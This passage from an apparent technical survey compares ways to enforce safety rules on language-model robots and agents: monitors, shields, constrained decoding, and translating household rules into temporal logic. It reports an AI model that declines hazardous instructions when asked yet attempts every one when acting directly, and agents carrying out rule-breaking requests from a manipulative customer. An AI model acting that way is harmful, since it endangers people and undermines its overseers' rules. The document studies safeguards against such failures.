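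Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tried a simpler check. Before the first movement, the program shows the model the camera images and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. The model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions in the first RoboHarm report of September 2026. When it controlled a small robot arm directly without the check, it attempted all 15 hazardous trials, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. When the program asked first, the model declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives.

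The check requires one extra call to the model, so it is worth adding. But with only 15 trials, the true share of such instructions that the model declines could be as low as 80%. Grover also used images recorded at the start of each trial and named the hazardous place in each instruction, so the test doesn't cover hazards that arise later or that the model has to infer from the scene.

### Why a path to acceptance isn't enough

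The Safety Chip and LogicGuard's verifier are monitors, not shields, although they block actions in advance. They differ from a shield in the test that an action has to pass:

- **Monitor:** some sequence of future truth values leads from the automaton's next state to an accepting state.
- **Shield:** some strategy keeps the rule from the next state onwards, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

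The monitor's test reveals conflicts between rules. If one rule requires a visit to the television after the book is on the shelf, and another forbids going to the television, the automaton has no path to an accepting state once the book is on the shelf. The Safety Chip therefore blocks the robot from putting it there. But the search covers only the automaton, in which any proposition can change at any time, so it may find a path that no robot could follow.

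Suppose a robot takes a hot pan out of the oven and its gripper can withstand the heat for only a short time. A rule requires the robot to set the pan down on a heatproof mat within N steps of taking it out. One mat is two moves from the oven, and a second mat is two moves beyond the first. Setting the pan down takes one step. The oven door closes by itself, so the robot can't put the pan back. While the robot is on its way, somebody may put a bag on one mat, but not both, and leave it there.

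The smallest N at which the robot may take out the pan depends on what the check includes:

| Basis of the check | Smallest N |
|---|---|
| The rule's automaton | 1 |
| The automaton and a fixed map with both mats free | 3 |
| The automaton and a model in which a bag may cover one mat | 5 |

The automaton contains no distances, so it has a path in which the pan is on a mat one step after leaving the oven. With the map, the check counts two moves and then one step to set the pan down. In the third row, the robot may find the first mat covered and need two more moves to reach the second.

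At N = 4, the monitor lets the robot take out the pan. The robot reaches the first mat after two steps and finds a bag on it. It needs three more steps but has only two. The monitor allows one more move, because the automaton still has a path in which the pan is on a mat by the deadline. After that move, the monitor blocks everything except setting the pan down on a mat, but the nearest free mat is one move away. Reprompting can't help, because no possible action satisfies the rule. Stopping the robot, which is how the Safety Chip handles planners that can't revise their plans, would also break the rule.

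A shield would have blocked the robot from taking out the pan, just as the earlier shield kept the kitchen robot from turning on the stove while low on charge. The planner could then have left the pan in the oven or asked someone to keep the mats clear.

The two tests give the same result when the robot can obey the rule through its own actions alone. For example, it can always obey "don't go to the kitchen before the bathroom" by staying out of the kitchen, since nothing else will move it there. Many of the rules in the Safety Chip experiments are like this. The VirtualHome tasks were also all achievable under their rules, and the Spot tests assumed no mechanical failures. Little in the environment could therefore force a violation, so the 100% safety rate doesn't show how well the method would work in a kitchen where other people are moving things around.

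### Adding a model of the world

The Safety Chip uses a little knowledge about the world. Yang and colleagues assume that the program can predict how the next action will change the propositions, and for Spot they added a check that rules out impossible actions, such as picking up the mail from across the room. The program still cannot determine whether the robot could follow the rest of the path to acceptance.

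*SOTERIA* checks the whole plan before the agent acts, though so far only for software agents. Every tool has a contract, which states what must be true before the agent uses the tool and what will be true afterwards. The language model writes a plan with branches for different results, and a verifier tries to prove that every branch satisfies the contracts and the rules, and that the plan can't get stuck. For a robot, the contract for "open the fridge" might require a free gripper. The verifier would then reject a plan in which the robot picks up a heavy dish with both arms before opening the fridge.

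A monitor also checks each call during execution. If it blocks a call, the agent can consult the verified plan for another route. He and colleagues counted no violations across 207 tasks and four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose to 88%, compared with 56% for the best competing method. The share for shop tasks rose from 46.5% to 90.4%.

The absence of violations applies only to the formal rules, some of which the researchers corrected or added while auditing the results. With verified plans but no monitor, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, still committed 12 violations in 50 airline tasks, because an agent can depart from its plan and the verifier can't prove every plan correct. The extra planning raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from about 32 to 80 cents.

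Contracts describe what the agent's own actions do, so to cover the bag on the mat, the model must also include what other people might do between those actions. It must not treat a mat as free just because no bag appears in its list of objects, as with an unseen stove. For this reason, *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) proposes checking plans against an ontology, a formal description of objects and their properties in which a missing fact counts as unknown.

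If the result of a tool call contradicts the tool's contract, *SOTERIA* aborts the task because the proof no longer applies. Aborting is sensible for a booking system, but a robot holding a hot pan needs a safe way to finish what it has started.

A simulator can supply the missing behaviour without a hand-made model, but only for the simulated runs. Zhan and colleagues run each task five times, merge the runs into a tree and check every branch. They describe this as detecting violations, not proving safety. If somebody covers the first mat on one trip in ten, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it is never covered in five simulated trips. A shield's game includes the possibility of a covered mat, however rare it is.

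Solving such a game for a whole home is infeasible because a hundred objects can produce thousands of propositions. In the pan example, the robot can be in five places, the mats have three possible states (both free, or a bag on one or the other), and at N = 5 the step count since the robot took out the pan runs from 0 to 5. This gives only 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 combinations, which a computer can analyse almost instantly. An engineer could therefore build small shields for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as taking out a hot pan or lighting a burner, and use a monitor for rules like the order of rooms.

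## Can rules be enforced while the plan is being generated?

Constrained decoding removes outputs that would break a rule while the language model is generating the plan, so a forbidden step never appears in it. A program that reprompts the model can only ask for another step after the model has proposed a forbidden one.

### Masking tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score ℓ(v) for every token v in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

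p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to these probabilities. The network then computes new scores for the next token.

A program forbids a token by setting its score to −∞. The token's probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to 1. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) gives the example of a drone that may not visit landmark A before landmark B. After the word "Goto", the model gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, which leaves 0.02 for everything else. Forbidding A leaves a total of 0.25, and dividing by this total raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16.

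The calculation is the same as for action masks in reinforcement learning, although a language model was usually not trained with the mask. Programmers already use this kind of masking widely to make models produce correctly formatted data and valid database queries, as *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) describes.

### A three-action plan, token by token

Suppose a kitchen robot has three skills, and the model writes their names with these tokens:

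- **grab salmon:** "grab", "sal", "mon"
- **grab salad:** "grab", "sal", "ad"
- **wash gripper:** "wash", "gripper"

The plan must consist of exactly three actions, and after touching raw salmon the robot must wash its gripper before it touches salad. The mask needs two automata. The grammar automaton reads the tokens and tracks the position within the current action and the number of finished actions. The rule automaton has the states Clean and Soiled, as in the raw-meat example, and changes state only when an action is complete.

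The program runs both automata side by side, as in the product game. It allows a token if at least one sequence of further tokens still leads to a complete plan that keeps the rule. One possible run looks like this:

| Text so far | Rule's state | Allowed tokens | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Clean | grab, wash | grab |
| grab | Clean | sal | sal |
| grab sal | Clean | mon, ad | mon |
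| grab salmon | Soiled | grab, wash | wash |
| grab salmon, wash | Soiled | gripper | gripper |
| grab salmon, wash gripper | Clean | grab, wash | grab |
| grab salmon, wash gripper, grab | Clean | sal | sal |
| grab salmon, wash gripper, grab sal | Clean | mon, ad | ad |

In the fourth row the robot may not touch salad, but the mask still allows "grab" because the robot may take the salmon again. If the model had chosen "grab" there, the mask would have removed "ad" two tokens later.

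If salad were the only thing the robot could grab, the mask would have to remove "grab" itself. A program that checked only finished actions would let the model write "grab sal" and then have no allowed token left. It can avoid getting stuck by searching the product for a complete plan, as here, or by going back to the start of the action and trying a different action.

### SELP: masks for robot task plans

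SELP, which Wu and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, checks each action once the model has generated all of it. A program applies the same automaton test as the Safety Chip. If the action fails, the program sets that action's probability to zero instead of reprompting the model, and the model goes back to the start of the action and draws again.

For each command, SELP has a language model write 20 paraphrases and translate each into 10 LTL formulas. A program groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and keeps one from the largest group. This voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for commands to a robot arm. Wu and colleagues argue that a majority vote gives high confidence whenever single translations are right more than half the time, but this holds only if the errors are independent.

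The planner is Llama2-7b, a small open model, which the researchers trained on about 37,000 drone plans and 29,000 plans for the arm. To get these plans, they searched the automata for lawful ones, simulated them and kept the fastest. In the tests, a simulated drone visited rooms in a building with three or four floors, and a simulated arm moved coloured blocks from racks into boxes. Each of the 500 test tasks per robot came with one to five constraints, and the automata had about 350 states on average. A plan counted as safe if it satisfied the whole task specification:

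| Planner | Drone: safe plans | Drone: planning time | Arm: safe plans | Arm: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules in the prompt | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without training on plans | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| SELP without the mask | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
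| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

The mask added 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm, and roughly doubled the planning time. The comparison with the Safety Chip is less clear because SELP's planner had trained on thousands of similar tasks. Without that training, SELP did worse than the Safety Chip on the drone tasks and better on the arm tasks. Even so, a much smaller model with a mask came close to GPT-4 with reprompting and took less than half the time.

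SELP's safety rate stays below 100% partly because the mask enforces the translated formula, which was wrong for 2% of the drone commands and about 5% of the arm commands. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) objects that SELP needs formal rules for each task and was tested only in short simulations. The translator does some of the work of writing those rules. Wu and colleagues also flew a plan on a real drone, but all their safety rates come from simulation.

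### How masking distorts the plan

Suppose the kitchen robot's plan so far is "grab salmon". The model gives the next token a 0.9 probability of being "grab" and a 0.1 probability of being "wash". Without a mask, only 10% of its continuations after "grab" would follow the rules, because it nearly always goes on to grab the salad. All continuations after "wash" follow the rules.

The mask allows both tokens, so "grab" keeps its 90% probability. Two tokens later the mask removes "ad", and the robot grabs the salmon a second time. The plan obeys the rules, but the model would rarely have written it without the mask.

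A better answer would be to generate plans without a mask and keep only the lawful ones. Of all plans, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% start with "grab" and are lawful, and 10% start with "wash" and are lawful. Among the lawful plans, "grab" therefore has a share of

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 47%,

and "wash" has 53%. This is the true conditional distribution, meaning the model's own distribution restricted to lawful plans. To sample from it token by token, a program would have to use

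q(v) = p(v) · h(v) / Σ p(w) · h(w),

where h(v) is the probability that the model would finish lawfully after token v without a mask. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes this point in general form. Masking amounts to replacing h(v) with 1 whenever it is above zero, however small it is.

The distortion can be large. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar allows 17 strings, all equally likely under the model, and only one of them, 00000, starts with 0. The mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so 00000 comes up half the time instead of once in 17. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* tested 33 combinations of grammar and model and found that the samples matched the predicted masked distribution.

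Distorted probabilities can make a plan worse without making it break the rules. SELP's safe drone plans took 7.6% longer to carry out with the mask than without it, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the mask's effect on the probabilities. Part of the increase may instead come from harder tasks, since the averages cover only safe plans and the mask produced safe plans for more of the tasks.

### Lookahead, search and resampling

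The simplest remedy is to resample complete plans without a mask until one is lawful. This gives the exact conditional distribution. In the salmon example, 19% of plans are lawful, so it takes about five attempts on average. If one plan in a thousand is lawful, it takes a thousand. Without SELP's training, Llama2-7b produced no safe plans for drone tasks with four or five constraints, so resampling could have gone on indefinitely.

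Lookahead keeps the mask but also estimates h(v), for instance by sampling several continuations from each candidate action. With 20 possible actions and 50 continuations each, a single step of the plan requires 1,000 continuations. Sampling can also miss small values of h(v). If 1% of the continuations after an action are lawful, 50 samples contain none of them about 60% of the time, and the program would wrongly rule the action out. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a correction that needs less computation, and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* estimates h(v) or computes it in advance where the grammar permits.

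A search compares many partial plans instead of committing to one token at a time. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the conditions under which each action is possible to mask tokens and to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the plan. In the SELP experiments, exhaustive search took over two minutes per task and reached its five-minute limit on many tasks.

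A program can also generate several plans and pick the best. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) applies this to a driving model whose greedy plans kept the car waiting because the model's predictions of when to start were uncertain. Sampling from the same model produced better plans, and a second, trained network chose among them. Because that network can choose wrongly, the method improves plans but doesn't guarantee that they follow any rule.

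*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) changes a robot controller's action probabilities only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of rule satisfaction. It derives a formula for the new probabilities, so it doesn't need to run a search at every step.

### From the text of a plan to its execution

If the formula is right and the model finishes its plan, a mask guarantees that the text of the plan obeys the rule, but the robot may still break the rule while carrying out the plan. Suppose a drone may not enter the black room before the orange room. The plan "Goto yellow room, Goto orange room" obeys this rule, but the shortest flight between the two rooms may pass through the black one. To prevent this, a program has to predict the drone's path, which requires a model of how each action changes the drone's state (a dynamics model).

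SafeDec adds such a model. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug" directly into movements. The network's tokens are small actions like a step forward or a turn. For each possible action a, SafeDec predicts the next state f(x, a) from the current state x and masks the action if that state would violate a rule written in signal temporal logic. The check takes about a hundredth of a millisecond per step.

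A softer version of the hard mask uses the rule's margin, such as the distance to a forbidden zone. It leaves every action possible but adds β · exp(α · r) to the action's score, where r is the predicted margin and the engineer chooses α and β. Suppose two actions have equal scores, but one is predicted to end 0.5 metres outside the zone and the other 0.2 metres inside it. With α = 1 and β = 2, the first gets a probability of 84% and the second 16%. The robot may therefore still enter the zone, but it can also take a harmless action that the hard mask would have blocked because of a slightly wrong prediction.

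The researchers tested three networks, SPOC, PoliFormer and Flare, in simulated homes. The robot had to find objects while avoiding random zones of one square metre or staying within chosen rooms. They also tested a filter that replaces a forbidden action with a turn on the spot, which makes it a simple post-posed shield. The ranges cover the three networks, with 200 episodes for each figure:

| Method | Avoid zones: rule kept | Avoid zones: task done | Stay in rooms: rule kept | Stay in rooms: task done |
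|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72–77% | 82–82.5% | 68–78% | 81–81.5% |
| Filter | 100% | 72–78.5% | 100% | 66.5–72% |
| Hard mask | 100% | 72.5–81% | 100% | 67.5–76.5% |
| Soft version | 83–93% | 76–83.5% | 80–95.5% | 71.5–80% |

(For the filter and the forbidden zones, the paper's text gives 97% instead of the 100% in its results table.)

The hard mask completed 0.5 to 5 percentage points more tasks than the filter. In its version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues) reports a gain of 0.5 to 3 points. With 200 episodes, each success rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so any single difference is weak evidence, though all six in the 2025 paper favour the mask. A mask lets the network choose its second-best action, whereas this filter always substitutes a turn.

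Kapoor and colleagues say they aim to sample from the true conditional distribution, and that SafeDec satisfies the rule without distorting the model's distribution. The hard mask doesn't sample from the conditional distribution, because it removes actions one step at a time without weighting the remaining actions by how likely they are to be followed by a continuation that satisfies the rule.

The guarantee also depends on the dynamics model, which treats the robot as a point that drives forward and turns. When the researchers added random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step, the robots kept the rules slightly less often. The mask checks only the next predicted state, which is enough for a slow robot that can stop within one step, but a faster one would need the backward passes of a shield. SafeDec also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position.

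### AGENT-C: a solver inside the loop

Some rules depend on values that no finite automaton can list. For example, a customer-service agent must identify the customer who placed an order before looking up that order. An automaton for this rule would need separate states for every customer and order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a system for software agents. Instead of an automaton, it uses a constraint solver, which is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true.

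Developers write rules in a small language with words such as Before and After. The rule

Before(read(file = f₁), True, open(file = f₂), f₁ = f₂)

requires the agent to have opened a file before reading it. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to stored data, such as the payment method of an order. AGENT-C then handles each tool call as follows:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, the program deletes it and the model generates another.
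2. Once the call is complete, the program adds it to the record of earlier calls and asks the solver whether some continuation of this record could still satisfy all the rules.
3. If the solver finds one, the agent makes the call.
4. Otherwise the program backtracks, deleting the tokens back to the tool's name, and the model tries again with a penalty on the rejected call. After a set number of failures, the agent receives an error message instead.

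The solver therefore runs once per finished call and not at every token. Its test is a monitor's, not a shield's.

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, in which a second language model played the customer. The table shows results without and with AGENT-C, where a task counts as completed only if the agent also kept the rules:

| Model | Retail: rules kept | Retail: completed | Airline: rules kept | Airline: completed |
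|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% → 100% | 11% → 42% | 35% → 100% | 12% → 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |
| GPT-5 | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |

As with the Safety Chip, the 100% follows from the design, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose a lot for the small open models and by 2 to 5 points for the stronger ones. AgentSpec, which checks calls against hand-written triggers, completed 37% of the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B but 39% of the airline tasks, slightly more than AGENT-C. In 17 further retail tasks, the customer tried to make the agent break a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these without AGENT-C and in none with it.

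These tests did not involve robots, and the method relies on conditions that a robot rarely has. AGENT-C reads the state of the world from a database and assumes that no other program changes it in the meantime. It also increased the average time Qwen3-32B took to complete a task without a hostile customer from 333 to 480 seconds, and the solver may spend up to two minutes on a single check.

### Masking or reprompting?

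Masking requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which companies that offer their models only through an API generally don't provide. Kamath and colleagues therefore could not backtrack within a call for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these models, AGENT-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. The solver still checks every call before the agent makes it, so the choice between masking and reprompting affects cost and quality but not which rules the agent keeps.

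Kamath and colleagues measured the difference with Qwen3-8B, which allows both. The token counts are averages each time the agent runs the model:

| | Retail: backtracking | Retail: reprompting | Airline: backtracking | Airline: reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Tokens read | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Tokens written | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
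| Written tokens discarded | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Backtracking saves tokens because the model keeps the text before the rejected call and doesn't have to process the prompt again. However, the comparison may be unfair to reprompting, because in the published algorithm the model gets an error message only after several attempts have failed, whereas the Safety Chip explains every rejection.

Explaining why an action is forbidden can work better than masking it. If the kitchen robot's planner proposes "grab salad" after grabbing the salmon, the message "wash the gripper before touching salad" identifies the missing step. A mask only removes the salad option, and the model may select a second salmon instead. Wu and colleagues list the lack of such feedback as a limitation of SELP.

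For a household robot, the choice between reprompting a model and masking its probabilities will often depend on where the model runs and how quickly it must respond. There is time to reprompt a large commercial model that writes the plan a few times an hour. A controller that picks a movement several times a second is too fast for reprompting, but it usually runs on the robot itself, where a program can read and mask its probabilities.

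## How is a plain-language rule turned into a formula?

Shields, monitors and masks all enforce a formula, which may differ from what the household meant. Translating a sentence into a formula usually takes four steps. Yang and colleagues illustrate them with the rule "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge":

1. A language model finds the phrases that refer to things: "pie", "fish" and "fridge".
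2. A program maps each phrase to an object the robot knows. It converts the phrase and the objects' descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then picks the object with the most similar list.
3. A language model translates the sentence with placeholders. "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C).
4. The program puts the objects back, which gives ¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(fish, fridge).

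With placeholders, the model doesn't need to learn the names of objects, so it can learn from sentences about any home or city. But a wrong match in step 2 produces a formula that is correct except that it refers to the wrong thing. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, "fish" becomes salmon and "fridge" becomes freezer, and the second match would be a mistake in a kitchen that has both appliances.

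### Must the fish ever go into the fridge?

The U in this formula is the strong until. Weak until, W, also accepts traces in which the second claim never comes true:

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

The two versions of the rule differ in only one case:

| What the robot does | Strong until | Weak until |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the fish in the fridge, then picks up the pie | kept | kept |
| Picks up the pie while the fish is still out | broken | broken |
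| Puts the fish in the fridge and never touches the pie | kept | kept |
| Touches neither | broken | kept |

With strong until, the rule also requires the robot to put the fish away eventually, since φ U ψ is the same as (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ. The F ψ part is a liveness property, so only the weak version is a pure safety rule. The Safety Chip doesn't let a planner stop until it has met every requirement, so under the strong version a robot sent to vacuum the hall would have to put the fish away before it could stop. If there were no fish in the house, it could never finish.

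For such sentences, Yang and colleagues use the strong until in their illustration, but the weak until in their prompt's example translations and in the rules for the robot Spot.

Strong until is sometimes the right choice. Given the command "Go to the store, but only after the bank", the robot should visit both places. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, translate commands like this one into the form F store ∧ (¬store U bank) and use weak until for prohibitions. A speaker who says "before" or "after" could mean either strong or weak until.

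Neither version applies once the fish has been in the fridge, so the robot could put the fish in, take it out and then pick up the pie. If the fish has to be in the fridge whenever the robot holds the pie, the rule should be G(is_grabbed(pie) → is_in(fish, fridge)).

### "Always" and "after"

Conditional rules often leave out the word "always". Consider "If the gas alarm sounds, the burners must stay off from then on." Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, show their models a sentence of this form with a translation that would here be

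alarm → G ¬burner_on.

A formula with no temporal operator in front applies to the first step of the trace, so alarm → G ¬burner_on restricts the robot only if the alarm is already sounding when the trace begins. If the alarm goes off later, the robot may still light the burners. The household presumably means G(alarm → G ¬burner_on), which applies whenever the alarm sounds.

Bayat and colleagues add the outer G only when the sentence contains a word such as "globally". *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) adds it to a sentence that merely begins with "If". A model that always follows one convention will lose points on the test that uses the other.

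"After" raises the question of how long a ban lasts. For "Don't touch salad after touching raw meat", the pattern that Liu and colleagues use gives

G(touch(meat) → X G ¬touch(salad)),

which bans the robot from touching salad for ever. It also allows a two-armed robot to touch both at the same step, because X starts the ban one step later. Yang and colleagues leave out the X in similar rules, which closes that gap. The household probably wants the ban to end when the robot washes its gripper:

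G(touch(meat) → (¬touch(salad) W wash(gripper))).

### Textual match and logical equivalence

To measure accuracy, researchers compare each translation with a reference formula. Textual match requires the same symbols in the same order, so it rejects F bank ∧ F store if the reference is F store ∧ F bank, and ¬F smoke if the reference is G ¬smoke, although the formulas in each pair mean the same thing. A score that gives partial credit for similar text can rate a wrong translation too highly, because the strong and weak versions of the pie rule differ by only one letter.

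Two formulas are logically equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both. To test this, a program searches for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. For the two versions of the pie rule, it would find the trace in which the robot touches neither the pie nor the fish. Equivalence is the better measure, but a nearly correct formula scores no better than a completely wrong one, and the result is reliable only if the reference formula is correct.

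The test sentences can also be wrong. Bayat and colleagues generated formulas, converted them into English and had language models paraphrase the results. They then inspected every paraphrase that none of the tested models had translated correctly. Rewriting 29% of the paraphrases raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points, which means many of the apparent translation errors came from faulty paraphrases.

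### How accurate are the translators?

Three well-known methods date from 2023. Lang2LTL, by Liu and colleagues, follows the four steps above. NL2TL has a large language model insert the placeholders and a smaller, specially trained model translate the sentence. nl2spec prompts a large model and lets a person check the translation, but the user must supply the propositions.

Liu and colleagues trained Lang2LTL's translation model on 49,655 sentences built from 47 formula templates. The full system correctly translated 81.8% of commands about 21 cities not used in training. Finding the phrases that name landmarks and matching them to the right landmarks each worked about 98% of the time, so most of the errors probably arose in translating the sentence into a formula. Accuracy fell when the test formulas had structures missing from the training data, and fell furthest for entirely new types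 of pattern. In a demonstration on the Spot robot, the system handled "go to wooden bookshelf at least five times" but failed on "visit counter at least six times".

Later tests show how much the result depends on the dataset:

| Test | Translator | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, traffic and rescue rules, with placeholders supplied | NL2TL | 100% |
| The same rules, with propositions to be identified | NL2TL | 46–60% |
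| Varied formulas, with placeholders supplied | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% |
| Varied formulas, with placeholders supplied | GPT-5.5 | 63–67% |
| Similar formulas, worded as instructions to a robot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

The first two rows come from English and colleagues. Their sentences require a translator to recognise, for instance, that "the glass for alcoholic beverage" means wine_glass. They used small models such as GPT-4.1-mini for this matching step, so newer models might do better. Lang2LTL's 98% came from an easier task, in which a program compared descriptions of places with entries on a map.

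*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found the same weakness when it tested more complex requirements. GPT-4o wrote valid LTL for 78% of them but a correct formula for only 14.7%, mainly because it used the wrong propositions or made them up. Lang2LTL was correct on 2.1%, and the best system was correct on 27.8%.

The other three rows come from Bayat and colleagues. English and colleagues had used only 43 templates, so Bayat and colleagues generated 897 different formulas, some with up to nine nested temporal operators. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested and as their automata grew, but sentence length mattered much less. A long list of rooms to avoid is therefore easier to translate than a short sentence with one "until" inside another.

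*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) similarly reports that models handled most requirements well and that a regular structure helped more than apparent simplicity. Every model perfectly translated one requirement that the researchers had rated as hard. In another, the models often reversed the "if … then". For a kitchen robot, the rule "use the knife only if you are alone" should become G(use_knife → alone). The reverse, G(alone → use_knife), would require the robot to use the knife whenever it was alone.

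Most household rules are far simpler than randomly generated formulas, so the 68% is probably too pessimistic for them. Translating each rule separately, as the Safety Chip does, also keeps the formulas short. But even the best current models make too many mistakes for a household to use their formulas without checking them, and unchecked formulas made the Safety Chip less safe.

### Patterns, paraphrases and example traces

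A catalogue of patterns reduces the number of ways a translation can go wrong. Menghi and colleagues compiled one for robots from hundreds of missions described in ordinary language, and Liu and colleagues adapted 15 of its patterns. Four of them suit household rules:

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global avoidance | G ¬a | Never enter the nursery |
| Past avoidance | ¬a W b | Don't pick up the pie before the fish is in the fridge |
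| Delayed reaction | G(a → F b) | If you open the fridge, close it later |
| Prompt reaction | G(a → X b) | If the pan smokes, turn off the burner at the next step |

The translator then only has to choose a pattern and fill in the gaps, though it can choose the wrong pattern. Catalogues and prompts also contain mistakes. For "visit a at least once", Liu and colleagues' published table gives ¬F a, which means "never visit a". One example in Yang and colleagues' prompt pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B, so a model that imitates this example will reverse the rule.

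A majority vote among several translations, as in SELP, can't remove a misreading that most of them share. Bayat and colleagues instead translate the finished formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. A program writes the English from fixed phrases, so a language model can't hide a mistake. This works well for a reversed "if" or a missing "always", but not for confusion between strong and weak until. The program renders the strong form, φ U ψ, as "φ holds until ψ holds", and a user who meant the weak form might well accept that wording.

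To choose between U and W, the program could ask the user about an example trace, such as "The robot leaves both the pie and the fish alone all day. Is that allowed?" Anyone in the household can answer this without knowing any logic. The equivalence test can supply such examples automatically by finding a trace that satisfies one candidate formula but not the other.

For every sentence in their datasets, English and colleagues provide one trace that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it. On the rescue rules, NL2TL's formulas classified the satisfying trace correctly 75% of the time and the violating trace 79% of the time, but both only 54% of the time. Users should therefore see examples of both kinds. A formula that passes on both may still fail on a third trace.

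### Can experts spot a wrong formula?

Yang and colleagues rely on experts to approve each formula, arguing that checking a formula is easier than writing one. They cite *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL. That study began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed the mistake.

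Greenman and colleagues asked students who had taken a logic course, and researchers who already knew LTL, to translate in both directions. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. The shares of wrong answers were:

| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

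The most common error in writing formulas was a missing G. When reading formulas, about half of the 2021 students and two of the researchers confused strong until with weak until. In one of the subtler mistakes, several researchers translated "the red light is on in exactly one state" into a formula equivalent to F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This requires only that the light eventually goes off for good, so the light could flash many times before that.

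The results support the claim that reading formulas is easier than writing them. However, the study didn't test the reviewer's task, which is to compare a sentence with a finished formula. Seeing the sentence may help a reviewer, or it may lead them to read the expected meaning into a wrong formula. The participants also had no software to show them example traces. Even so, if researchers misread 15% of short formulas about coloured lights, a rule about a gas stove needs more than one expert's approval.

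Small error rates add up over a whole set of rules. If a household has ten rules and each formula is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If a reviewer corrects four out of five errors, each formula is right with probability 0.99, and the chance that all ten are right rises to about 90%. As with camera labels, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a translator that mistranslates one "before" will probably mistranslate the others the same way. A reviewer who finds a strong until in one prohibition should therefore recheck every rule with the same wording.

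## Where do the rules for a household robot come from?

Even a correctly translated formula protects a household only from the hazard it describes. A kitchen robot can follow every rule about the stove, the battery and raw meat and still set a soft toy on a hot burner, because none of those rules covers toys. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, along with serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy and pointing a knife at a person. They argue that common-sense rules against such actions are hard to list exhaustively.

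A household robot will work among the pills, ladders and hot pans that injure people, and accident records suggest how long its list of rules would be. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) cite American figures of 62 million injuries and nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in 2023, and report that more than half of such deaths typically happen at home. They based test scenarios on a database that gathers about 500,000 injury reports a year from some 100 hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

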